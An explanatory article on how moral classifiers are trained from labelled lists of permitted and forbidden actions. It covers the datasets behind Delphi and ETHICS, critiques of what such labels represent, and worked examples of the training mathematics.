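# Training ethical classifiers from lists of permitted and forbidden actions

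## What a moral classifier is and what a list of actions gives it

A moral classifier is a program that takes a short description of an action and returns a judgement of whether the action is acceptable, either as a word, such as "wrong", or as a number on a scale. Developers usually build one from a language model and an action list. A language model is a program already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. An action list is a set of short descriptions of actions, each labelled with somebody's judgement of whether the action is permitted or forbidden. Five invented entries show why the task takes more than looking up words.

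| Action | Mark |
|---|---|
| kill time | permitted |
| kill people | forbidden |
| help a friend | permitted |
| help a thief | disputed |
| return a borrowed car | permitted |

"Kill" appears in two rows with opposite marks, so any rule based on the verb alone gets one of them wrong. (*The Moral Choice Machine*, a 2020 paper about extracting moral scores from ordinary text, uses the same pair.) "Help a thief" is harder because it could mean driving the getaway car or calling an ambulance, so people will picture different things and disagree. Some would want to know more before answering, but a program that receives only those three words usually has to return an answer.

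A company can use a moral classifier to hold back a chatbot's bad draft replies. The maker of a software agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions, can use one to screen each action before the agent takes it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) give both as eventual aims in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe similar applications for Delphi, their classifier of everyday situations, including detecting hate speech and steering agents away from harmful moves in text-based games. Other researchers want to learn about the people who wrote the text. *The Moral Choice Machine* compares moral opinion across books from different centuries, recent decades of news and the constitutions of 193 countries.

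Developers of moral classifiers can use an action list in three ways. They can train a classifier on it. In methods that need little or no training on verdicts, they can use a few of its entries to fix which end of a numerical scale counts as bad. Or they can withhold the list during development and use it to test the finished program.

### Permitted, forbidden and required

Philosophers call the status of an action under a set of duties its deontic status. For example, humming in your own kitchen is permitted, poisoning a neighbour's well is forbidden, and returning a borrowed car is required.

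These overlap, as the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) make plain. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". The other statuses then follow from obligation alone:

- p is forbidden when O(not p);
- p is permitted when O(not p) is false;
- p is optional when O(p) and O(not p) are both false.

If obligations never conflict, every action is exactly one of required, optional or forbidden, and "permitted" covers both the required and the optional. But someone who has promised one sister to attend a wedding and the other sister to stay away arguably has two conflicting obligations, which make attending both required and forbidden.

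A list that marks actions only as permitted or forbidden gives the same mark to returning a borrowed car, which is required, and humming in the kitchen, which is optional. A classifier trained on those marks isn't taught to distinguish the two. The list's maker can recover the lost information by adding the omission as a separate entry ("keep a borrowed car", forbidden), since an action is required exactly when not doing it is forbidden. Using more marks also helps, though they may not correspond exactly to "required", "optional" and "forbidden". The Delphi project uses "positive", "discretionary" and "negative". "Discretionary" is close to "optional", but "positive" differs from "required" because it includes good actions that you can usually decline, such as helping a friend move house.

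### What a label adds to raw text

The mark beside an action is its label. Google's teaching material defines a label as "the thing we're predicting". For the input "kill time", the label is "permitted".

Supervised learning means fitting a program to pairs of this sort, an input together with the output that should go with it. Wolfram's *machine learning paradigms* calls such pairs labelled examples. The program contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an action, it computes a probability for each possible label. A training procedure compares those probabilities with the label actually on the list and shifts the weights so that the listed label becomes more probable next time. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique of Delphi, write down the quantity that they presume its training makes as large as possible:

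Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is the n-th situation on the list, jₙ is the judgement a person gave of it, and p(jₙ | sₙ) is the probability the program assigns to that judgement. If the person judged "kill time" to be permitted and the program gives that judgement a probability of 0.9, the row adds about −0.1 to the total. At a probability of 0.1, it would add about −2.3. Confident mistakes therefore lower the total a lot, and training corrects them most strongly. Nothing in the formula is specific to ethics, so the procedure would run unchanged if the judgements were replaced with the names of tree species.

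Unsupervised learning uses no labels. For example, a program might process a million news articles and group words that appear in similar contexts. (Textbooks often call this "self-supervised" learning when the text itself supplies the words to predict.) Such a program can learn a good deal about the difference between killing time and killing people, because the first phrase appears near words like "airport" and "magazine" and the second near "police" and "weapon". Ordinary text also contains plenty of moral opinion, but it is scattered among reports, jokes and fiction, and a murder may appear in a detective novel without any moral judgment of it. A label, by contrast, attaches a verdict from a fixed vocabulary to a particular action. Hendrycks and colleagues connect this to David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be, and remark that it is not obvious in advance whether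 training on language should provide much understanding of what ought to be.

Fine-tuning combines the two kinds of learning. Developers take a language model already trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text, such as web pages, and train it further on a smaller, specific set of examples, such as ten thousand labelled actions. The model learns from the general training that a getaway car has to do with robbery, and from the labelled actions which actions are permitted or forbidden.

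### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or a sentence, arranged so that texts with similar uses get similar vectors. The idea rests on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, introduce it with simple counts. Count how often "computer", "data" and "pie" appear within a few words of a target word in Wikipedia, and the targets get these vectors:

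- cherry: (2, 8, 442)
- strawberry: (0, 0, 60)
- digital: (1670, 1683, 5)

The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. HexDocs' *Cosine Similarity* gives the formula:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For cherry and strawberry the result is almost exactly 1, and for cherry and digital it is about 0.02. Cherry has far larger counts than strawberry, but this doesn't affect the result because the measure depends only on the vectors' directions. Current systems make the same comparison, but they replace the raw counts with shorter vectors computed by a neural network, and can produce one for a whole sentence.

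Cosine similarity measures how similarly phrases are used, not whether people approve of what they describe. "Praise a child" and "scold a child" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings may well lie close together. To get a moral score out of an embedding, somebody has to decide which direction counts as good, and a list of judged actions can provide anchors for that direction. In the simplest version, a developer picks one accepted action and one condemned action as anchors, then subtracts a new action's similarity to the condemned one from its similarity to the accepted one. If the similarities are 0.6 to the accepted action and 0.4 to the condemned one, the new action scores 0.2 on the acceptable side. The human verdicts enter only through the choice of anchors, and everything else comes from patterns in unlabelled text.

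### Thresholds, accuracy and correlation

Many classifiers first produce a number, then compare it with a cut-off, called the classification threshold, to reach a verdict. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* points out that this threshold is chosen by a human, not learned in training. A classifier's apparent moral strictness therefore depends partly on that choice. For example, if a classifier gives "help a thief" an acceptability of 0.6, the verdict is "permitted" with a threshold of 0.5 and "forbidden" with a threshold of 0.8, even though the program and its training are the same.

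To test a classifier, developers divide the labelled examples into a training set, which they fit the program to, and a test set, which they hold back. If "kill time" is in the training set, the program may label it correctly only because it has memorized the label. A correct label for "kill an hour", which is in the test set, is better evidence that the program can handle new cases.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so 40 right out of 50 is 80%. "Correct" here means only that the prediction matches the label. A poor program can still have high accuracy. If 90 of 100 test actions are permitted, a program that always answers "permitted" scores 90% even though it can't tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, though few people would consider forbidding "kill time" as serious an error as permitting "kill people".

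When the labels are ratings on a scale, researchers often report a correlation instead, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose people rate smiling at a neighbour 7 out of 7, jumping a queue 4 and robbing a neighbour 1, while a program gives the same actions 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The usual (Pearson) correlation is a perfect 1, because equal steps in one set match equal steps in the other. But if the program permits every action that scores above 0.5, it permits all three, including the robbery. A high correlation therefore shows that the program has the order and spacing of the actions about right, but not whether its threshold correctly separates permitted actions from forbidden ones.

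### Predicting a judgement and establishing that it is true

If a classifier returns "wrong" for "eat horse meat", that might mean that most of the people who labelled its list would call it wrong, which anyone can check by asking them. It might also mean that eating horse meat is wrong, which a survey cannot settle without further argument. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an earlier account of Delphi. They call "people think abandoning babies is bad" descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" prescriptive.

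Most builders claim only to predict what people think. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their models "predict widespread moral judgments". Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict judgements, not to prescribe a "moral truth", and they released their list without necessarily endorsing its labels. This claim is easy to overstate. In the 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" in most test cases. In the later journal article, they wrote that its predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers", which is what the test measured.

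LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, explain why the stronger claim fails. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that collected people's choices about hypothetical car accidents, but their reasoning also applies to lists of actions. The answers are sociological facts about how a group of people responded, and treating them as the standard of right action derives an "ought" from an "is". Measuring how ethical a program is would also require moral facts to measure it against, and philosophers dispute whether there are any. Moral realists hold that moral facts exist independently of what anyone believes. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, and non-cognitivists hold that moral claims cannot be true or false. The argument does not refute the modest claim, because predicting labels does not require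 settling any of these questions.

Jiang and colleagues do leave open the stronger one. They suggest that if moral truths exist, averaging many people's judgements might approach them, much as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar comes close to the true number. But averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. They also note that smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal in much of the world. A list from that period would presumably have marked it permitted, and adding more labellers from the same period would have made the mistake look more certain. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that crowds share prejudices, and they take no position on whether moral truths exist.

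Talat and colleagues agree that a classifier can at best mimic the population that supplied its labels. But they argue that a program that gives moral verdicts is prescribing, whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgement is by nature a statement about how things ought to be. Jiang and colleagues respond by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has gathered moral opinions in many countries since 1981 and reports the dominant ones without recommending them. The comparison is fair as far as the makers' intentions go, but the outputs differ. A survey report identifies the respondents and gives percentages, while Delphi returns "it's wrong" with no mention of who thinks so. A developer could remove some of that difference by changing the wording, but how the classifier is used matters more. A company that blocks every message its classifier marks as forbidden has chosen to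 enforce the labellers' opinions on people who took no part in the labelling.

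## How the lists are written and labelled

Making an action list involves choosing the actions, wording them, collecting judgements of them and deciding what to do when the judges disagree. Researchers took different approaches to these steps in four lists they built in 2020 and 2021.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects short rules of everyday conduct, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS, a set of five tasks. In its commonsense morality task, a classifier judges whether a narrator did something clearly wrong. *Moral Stories* (2020) contains short narratives in which a character can reach the same goal by following a rule or by breaking it. Jiang and colleagues combined material from all three with two other collections to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they used to train Delphi.

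| List | Size | Source of the actions | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 292,000 rules about 104,000 situations | Reddit, short stories, an advice column | 137 crowdworkers, nearly all long resident in the US | Five grades from "very bad" to "very good", plus other attributes |
| ETHICS commonsense morality | About 10,000 short and 11,000 long scenarios | Crowdworkers' inventions; Reddit posts | English speakers in the US, Canada and Britain; Reddit voters | Clearly wrong, or not |
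| Moral Stories | About 12,000 stories | Rules from Social Chemistry 101 | Crowdworkers | Moral or immoral |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | 1.7 million entries | The lists above and two others | The annotators of those lists | Positive, discretionary or negative; or agree/disagree; plus a short phrase |

Crowdworkers are people paid to do small online tasks, in these cases through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. An annotator is anyone who supplies labels.

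### Choosing and wording the actions

Forbes and colleagues started from one-sentence situations. They took 32,000 titles from a Reddit forum for confessions and 30,000 from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They also took 30,000 sentences from a collection of everyday short stories and 12,000 headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby. Because they copied only the titles of the Reddit posts, a worker would see "banning my ex from my Spotify account" without the story behind the ban. The situations lean towards things people feel guilty about or argue over, although the short stories offset this somewhat.

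A crowdworker then wrote one to five rules inspired by each situation, as if explaining good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old. Every rule had to contain an action and a judgement, and make sense to someone who had not seen the situation. The hardest requirement was the right level of generality. The guidelines give the example of someone who did not tip a cashier last Tuesday. "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" is too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague, but a rule that customers usually needn't tip cashiers in shops is acceptable.

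The label applies to the action in the rule, which may differ from the action in the situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues give four rules, including that injuring a person is unacceptable, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. None of them settles whether this particular punch was wrong. A classifier can learn the competing considerations from such rules, but not how to weigh them against each other.

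Hendrycks and colleagues had crowdworkers write the short ETHICS scenarios in pairs. The narrator does something clearly wrong in one scenario and something "not clearly wrong" in a similarly worded one. The second label covers good, neutral and debatable acts, so it does not mean that an act is permitted. The researchers avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment. For the long scenarios, which run to as many as six paragraphs, they used posts from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

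For *Moral Stories*, a worker received a rule from Social Chemistry 101 and wrote a story with a situation, an intention, one action that follows the rule, one that breaks it, and a consequence of each. The instructions require an intention that does not overlap with the rule. If the rule is about leaving tips, the character should want to pay for a meal, which can be done with or without a tip. Both actions must achieve the intention, which should stop a classifier from using the shortcut that characters who get what they want are good and those who fail are bad.

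### Where the labels come from

One might picture a person reading an action and reporting an opinion of it. Much of the labelling on these lists works differently.

In Social Chemistry 101, a worker splits a finished rule into its action and its judgement, then fills in a form about both. The worker picks the grade from "very bad" to "very good" that matches what the rule's writer meant, even if they disagree with it. Any disagreement goes into a separate field, where the worker estimates what share of people would probably accept the judgement. The form's example of a rule that about half of people would accept is "It's okay to have an abortion". Other fields record whether the action is legal, how much cultural pressure surrounds it, and whether the rule concerns morality, social norms or advice.

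Workers for *Moral Stories* write each action to fit a label chosen in advance. A worker is told to write an action that breaks the rule, and Jiang and colleagues later mark that action as bad. Someone who considers tipping a harmful custom could follow this instruction by writing about leaving no tip, without believing that it is wrong.

Writers of the short ETHICS scenarios were also told to describe something wrong or something not clearly wrong, but five other workers then relabelled each scenario. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only those on which at least four of the five agreed. For the long scenarios, they added up the upvotes on every comment that gave a clear verdict, and kept posts with at least 100 votes, 95% of them on one side. But Reddit users can read each other's arguments before they vote, so 100 votes carry less information than 100 independent opinions.

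### What happens to disagreement

The simplest way to merge several judgements is a majority vote. If three of five people mark "help a thief" as forbidden, it is labelled "forbidden", just as it would be if all five had. A classifier trained on the merged label cannot learn that the vote was close.

ETHICS mostly avoids this problem by discarding actions that people disagree about, but the filter is fairly loose. If the population is evenly split over an action and five people judge it independently, at least four will agree, and the action will pass, 37.5% of the time (12 in 32). If 80% of people consider the action wrong, it passes about 74% of the time. The filter works as well as it does because the writers were already trying to write clear cases.

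Discarding contested actions creates a different gap, because the classifier is trained on no examples of controversy. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models trained on clear cases were less certain about contested ones, using about 1,000 long scenarios on which Reddit users had split roughly evenly. Given one clear and one contested scenario, the models were less certain about the contested one only 53 to 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

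Only one person labelled most of the rules in Social Chemistry 101. The list has 365,000 completed forms for 292,000 rules, an average of 1.25 each, so a typical label reflects one person's reading of one person's rule. The instructions also discouraged workers from writing a rule and its reverse for the same situation. This caused problems for *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), a study of how particular Reddit users reach their verdicts, because many situations had only a few rules, and in most of those the rules supported only one side. The researchers added rules by replacing judgement words with their opposites until every situation had five. The added rules supply the missing side, but they aren't evidence that anybody holds that view.

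That study focused on the 30 users who had commented most on the situations in Social Chemistry 101. If a list records who gave each verdict instead of merging the verdicts, a program can predict that one person would object and another would not. This requires many judgements from each person, and a list that divides its actions among many annotators may not have enough.

### Turning entries into questions and answers

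The Norm Bank has 1,670,620 entries. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry 101, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 21,000 from ETHICS and 28,000 from Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts that annotators marked for offensiveness and prejudice. The remaining 28,000 are comparisons between two actions from the Scruples collection, which Jiang and colleagues treat as secondary.

These sources have different formats, and Delphi's users might type a statement or a question. Jiang and colleagues therefore rewrote the entries with templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with a slot for the action. Their examples include the following.

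| Form | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Change plans if there's a good reason | It's okay |
| Action as a question | Can I change plans if there's a good reason? | It's okay |
| Rule as written | It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend | Yes, it's ok |
| Rule with its judgement reversed | It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend | No, it's ok |

Turning scenarios into questions sometimes produces clumsy wording, such as "Is I used the food with permission a good behavior?", which comes from an ETHICS scenario. Jiang and colleagues also varied the grammar, using forms such as "eating pizza", "ate pizza" and "eat pizza", so that a change of tense would not change Delphi's answer.

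The templates are useful for that purpose, but they make the list look broader than it is. Jiang and colleagues show six forms for an action from *Moral Stories*: the action alone, the action with its situation, and the action with both situation and intention, each as a statement and as a question. Each story has two actions and so produces twelve entries, which means the 144,000 entries come from 12,000 stories. The 21,000 entries from ETHICS come from about 10,500 short scenarios, each used once as a statement and once as a question. Since *Moral Stories* took its rules from Social Chemistry 101, about 95% of the Norm Bank derives from the rules that 137 people helped to write and label.

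Some of the "1.7 million judgements" also come only indirectly from human judgement. A program reversed the rule about turning down trips and supplied the matching "no", without any annotator considering the reversed version. For ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, the researchers wrote lists of phrases such as "It's good" or "It's bad" by hand, then sampled one to fit each label.

### Etiquette, prudence and morality under one label

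Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that many of the judgements behind Delphi are not moral judgements. Delphi outputs "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unhealthy but hardly unethical. It outputs "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant, although the first concerns a religious rule and the second a medical risk. The word "should" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks "Should I do my homework?" may want to know what would satisfy their desires, what would serve their goals or what the rules demand, and only the last of these could be an ethical question.

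These examples are outputs of the program, so they don't prove on their own that the list contains the same mixture, but Social Chemistry 101 does contain it. Its form has four categories of rule: morality, social norms, advice ("It's good to take medicine your doctor prescribes") and plain statements about how things are ("It is nice to be tall"). Forbes and colleagues added the categories to separate the rules they most wanted from the others, but they used every rule in their own experiments and suggested that later researchers might filter them. In describing what they carried over to the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues list the action, the situation and the judgement, but not the category or the estimate of how many people would agree.

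Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing work in moral psychology which argues that no coherent line separates moral rules from social conventions. This is a reasonable defence for etiquette, since shouting in a library is both rude and unkind to the people trying to read. It is weaker for the soy milk example, where only the drinker is at risk. A company that blocks everything its classifier labels "bad" treats an imprudent lunch the same as a theft, and cannot tell the two apart from the label alone.

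### Missing circumstances

A short description leaves the annotator to imagine the details. Talat and colleagues point to "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", from one of Delphi's comparisons, which could mean that the victim was holding a cheeseburger or that the attacker used one as a weapon. They also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. A person's judgement of a short written description may therefore be a poor guide to what they would think in the actual situation.

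Hendrycks and colleagues ask the annotators of ETHICS to assume ordinary circumstances and that the text contains everything relevant. ETHICS therefore marks "I broke into a building" as wrong, even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. This assumption makes the labels more consistent, but a classifier trained on them learns a default for the ordinary case. A user who types the same sentence about a burning building, without mentioning the fire, hasn't given the classifier the information it needs.

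The Norm Bank supplies more context for many entries. In one example from *Moral Stories*, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. Longer versions add that he failed a big test and wants to release his frustration physically. All six versions are labelled "It's fine" because the template copies the action's label to every version. Such entries can teach a classifier to ignore details that make no difference. The classifier needs separate entries with different labels to learn that a detail can reverse a verdict, as when helping a friend becomes helping a friend spread fake news.

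### Whose judgements

Of the 137 people who worked on Social Chemistry 101, 55% were women, 89% identified as white, and 7% identified as Black. Among them, 44% had a bachelor's degree and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues therefore limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America.

The first account of Delphi described the Norm Bank as diverse, but Talat and colleagues pointed out in their 2021 response that it gave no evidence that the annotators differed in age, gender or background. In the later journal article, Jiang and colleagues say the judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the US. They add that they had no direct access to the original annotators and could only repeat what the makers of each source list had reported.

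Forbes and colleagues tested whether their workers' backgrounds affected the labels by having 50 workers label each of 400 rules. Women and city dwellers expected somewhat more people to agree with a judgement, but the effects were small. Only education had a statistically significant link with the grade from "very bad" to "very good", and that effect was even smaller. This is weak evidence that the workers shared a morality, because the form asked them to report the rule writer's judgement, not their own. The experiment also could not detect differences between these workers and people in other countries.

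Hendrycks and colleagues made a more direct comparison by having ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short scenario in the ETHICS test set. The workers' majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. But the test set contained only scenarios on uncontroversial subjects that had already passed the agreement filter, so there could still be large differences over scenarios that people had left out or never thought to write.

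American writers would probably not think to list eating with the left hand, which many people in India and Sri Lanka consider unclean and offensive. Delphi classifies it as "normal" there, and Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has adopted its annotators' default judgement. Delphi has learned some local customs. For example, it classifies a greeting kiss on the cheek as "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But a user has no easy way to tell which customs it has learned.

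*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) looks for such patterns in Delphi's broader moral outlook. The researchers put items from standard morality questionnaires to Delphi through its public website, which returned a phrase and a score of 1 for good, 0 for neutral or −1 for bad. Delphi's answers were sometimes inconsistent, but they tended to mirror the moral principles associated with the groups its annotators came from. Because the researchers could see only questions and answers, they could not separate the effect of the labels from that of the ordinary text used to train Delphi's underlying language model.

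In the 2025 journal article, Jiang and colleagues call for lists that represent a wider and ideally worldwide population, and cite research on "pluralistic value alignment", which aims to represent more diverse values in AI systems. More annotators from more places would help with the left-hand example, but merging their verdicts into one label would bring back the earlier problem, because a majority might still call the practice normal. The label would need to record where the judgement applies or who made it.

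### Are such labels fit for training?

More fundamentally, Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone knows what a representative sample of the situations that call for moral judgement would look like, and a program needs such a sample to learn from examples. They also see a conflict in collecting diverse views for a system that has to return one verdict. Disagreement is useful in a description of what people think, but in such a system somebody must resolve it, and averaging favours the majority. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A classifier trained on representative labels from those places could reproduce it.

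They conclude that public opinion at one moment is the wrong material. On their view, a society's ethics develops through argument, and people who reject the accepted view can eventually change it, as opponents of slavery did. A list records only one stage of that argument. The annotators also lose control of their contributions. Each could defend their own judgements if challenged, but no individual holds or answers for the new verdicts that a program computes from everyone's judgements.

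Jiang and colleagues reply that they only record what people judge. They start there partly because programs have trouble applying abstract principles when these conflict, as "it is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" do when someone lies to spare a partner's feelings. Starting from other people's judgements also leaves researchers less room to impose their own values, though Jiang and colleagues admit that it can't remove those values entirely. They take the approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to collect people's judgements of many cases and look for the principles behind them.

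Jiang and colleagues accept that learning from common judgements is not enough. Rawls later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice and common judgements can correct each other, and the researchers want the same for machines. They tried one form of correction by adding to the list. They selected about 78,000 questions that the public had typed into Delphi, many of them about gender, race and other social identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it where they thought it wrong. The researchers then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and these corrections.

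A test of Delphi and Delphi+ combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Every disagreement with a statement counted as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3% and Delphi+'s was 0.7%. When "have the right" was changed to "should have the right", the rates fell to 0.2% and 0.1%. The drop suggests that some of the original errors were responses to the statements as claims about how the groups are actually treated.

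The correction helps, but it also changes what Jiang and colleagues can claim for the list. Counting every disagreement with the Declaration as an error assumes that the Declaration is right, whatever the annotators think. The researchers made a defensible moral choice in assuming this, and they also chose which subjects needed correcting. Both sides agree that majority judgements sometimes need overruling, but they disagree about whether a research team can do this by adding examples or whether it takes a public argument that the people affected can join.

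### Right by luck

Even if every label on a list were correct, a classifier trained on it might give the right answers by accident. Philosophers use the term epistemic luck for cases in which someone forms a true belief by accident. For example, a person who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, but the clock would have shown the same time at any other minute.

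A classifier trained only on labelled examples depends on those labels being right. Suppose one team trains a classifier on a list that marks forced marriage as forbidden, and another trains an identical program on a list that marks it as permitted. Both programs fit their labels equally well and give their verdicts with equal confidence. The first is right because its makers happened to have the better list, and its training would have worked the same way with a worse one. Requiring more agreement among annotators doesn't remove this dependence, since it only selects among the same annotators' opinions.

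The argument is an objection to relying on a classifier's verdict as a reason to think an action is wrong, but not to the more modest aim of predicting judgements.

Training on pairs of actions and labels gives a program verdicts without the reasons for them, and teaches it to reproduce wrong labels as well as right ones. Children also learn much of their morality from what the adults around them praise and punish, and they don't choose the adults. But a person brought up to think forced marriage acceptable can later change their mind after hearing from someone who went through one, or after noticing that the practice conflicts with their other beliefs.

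## Training a classifier on labelled actions

A classifier learns from an action list a few entries at a time, and each entry slightly changes the numbers inside the model. Suppose an entry is "poison a neighbour's well", labelled forbidden. With only two possible labels, the classifier needs to produce a single number, the probability that the action is forbidden.

### One action, step by step

The language model splits the phrase into words and word fragments and gives each one a vector. Its layers then adjust each vector based on the surrounding words, so "well" ends up with a different vector in this phrase than in "sleep well". The classifier needs one vector for the whole phrase. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, adds a marker to the start of every text, and the classifier uses the vector BERT computes for that marker. This vector contains 768 numbers in the smaller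 version of BERT, but we use two here for simplicity and let x = (2, 1).

The classifier has a weight for each number in the vector, plus an extra number b, called the bias. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds everything up:

z = w · x + b

The result can be any number, so the logistic function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive values give probabilities near 1, and large negative values give probabilities near 0. If the weights are currently (−1, 0.6) and the bias is 0, then z is −1.4 and p is about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would label the poisoning as permitted. Statisticians call this kind of classifier logistic regression.

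The cross-entropy loss measures how far the probability is from the label:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the label is "forbidden" and 0 if it is "permitted". For a forbidden action, the second term disappears, leaving −ln p. If the model gives the action a 0.9 probability of being forbidden, the loss is 0.105. At a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.609, about fifteen times as much. Summed over the whole list, the loss is the negative of Talat and colleagues' sum of log probabilities, so training minimizes it.

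Calculus then gives the direction in which to change the weights. The loss changes with z at the rate p − y, which leads to this rule:

new w = w − η(p − y)x

The bias is updated in the same way, but without the factor x. The learning rate η scales the size of each step. At p = 0.2 the error p − y is −0.8, and at p = 0.9 it is only −0.1, so the mistaken prediction moves the weights eight times as far. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (−0.84, 0.68) and the bias becomes 0.08. The probability that poisoning the well is forbidden rises from 0.2 to about 0.285. The prediction is still wrong, but training usually makes several passes through the list, called epochs.

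The same step also changes the classifier's output for actions that aren't on the list. For another action with vector x′, z rises by 0.08 × (x · x′ + 1). If x′ points in nearly the same direction as x, as the vector for "poison the reservoir" might, x · x′ is large and the output for that action also moves towards "forbidden". If the two vectors are at right angles, x · x′ is zero and the output hardly changes. This lets the classifier classify new actions, but it also spreads a wrong label to every action with a similar vector.

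### Fixed embeddings and fine-tuning

The step above changed only the weights and the bias, not the vector x. This is called fitting a linear layer on fixed embeddings. With the smaller BERT, it means adjusting 769 numbers. It takes little computation, since the developer can calculate each action's vector once and reuse it, but the classifier can use only the information already in the vectors. If the vectors for "praise a child" and "scold a child" are almost the same, the weights have to separate the two actions using a very small difference.

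Fine-tuning also changes the language model. The training procedure works backwards from the loss through every layer, calculates how each of the model's weights contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them, about 110 million in the smaller BERT. The model then computes a different vector for "scold a child", and over many steps the vectors for praising and scolding can move apart because the two actions have different labels.

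This flexibility lets a model with 110 million adjustable numbers simply memorize a few hundred labelled actions, and large changes to those numbers can damage what the model learned from ordinary text. Developers therefore adjust them in very small steps and stop training early. In the next example, BERT's performance peaked after six epochs with a learning rate of 0.00004.

### A classifier trained on a children's comic

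*Goofus & Gallant* is an American comic strip that teaches children how to behave by showing Goofus doing the wrong thing and Gallant doing the right thing in a similar situation. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used the strip to train a classifier. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and labelled everything Goofus does as bad and everything Gallant does as good. They then replaced both names with pronouns so that the classifier couldn't rely on the names. They used half of the sentences for training and half for testing.

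Fine-tuned BERT labelled 90.8% of the test sentences correctly. Without training on the comic, it scored 61.4%. A network designed to detect positive and negative sentiment, then retrained on the comic, reached 75.4%. Twenty people who labelled sentences from the comic agreed with its labels 81.8% of the time. BERT's higher score does not make it a better moral judge than they were, because it had trained on almost 700 sentences with the comic's own labels, while the survey asked people to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context.

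In a harder test, Frazier and colleagues tried the classifier on other kinds of story. They used plot points from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for fiction writers, and plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*. Five crowdworkers labelled each event. The researchers kept the 555 *Plotto* events with at most one dissenting vote and the 445 science fiction events with none. They tested BERT and a similar model, XLNet, first after training on the comic alone and then after further training on the new kind of story.

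| Accuracy | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, comic only | 74.1% | 65.0% |
| XLNet, comic only | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| BERT, with additional training | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| XLNet, with additional training | 83.8% | 83.9% |

The transfer without additional training is less impressive than the researchers suggest when they call it highly accurate. Their other figures imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* events have the same label, so a program that always gave that label would do as well as BERT. For science fiction the figure is about 63%, and BERT does only slightly better. The classifiers did apply some of what they had learned to the new stories. The researchers also report the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for a program that gives every event the same label and 1 for a perfect one, and both models scored between 0.3 and 0.43 on both kinds of story. But they needed labels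 from the new stories to become reliable.

In a later version of the project, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the classifier was only detecting a cheerful or gloomy tone. They trained BERT on 832 of the sentences, and it labelled 94.05% of the other 555 correctly. An existing sentiment classifier scored 62.46% on the same sentences, so tone can explain only a small part of BERT's success.

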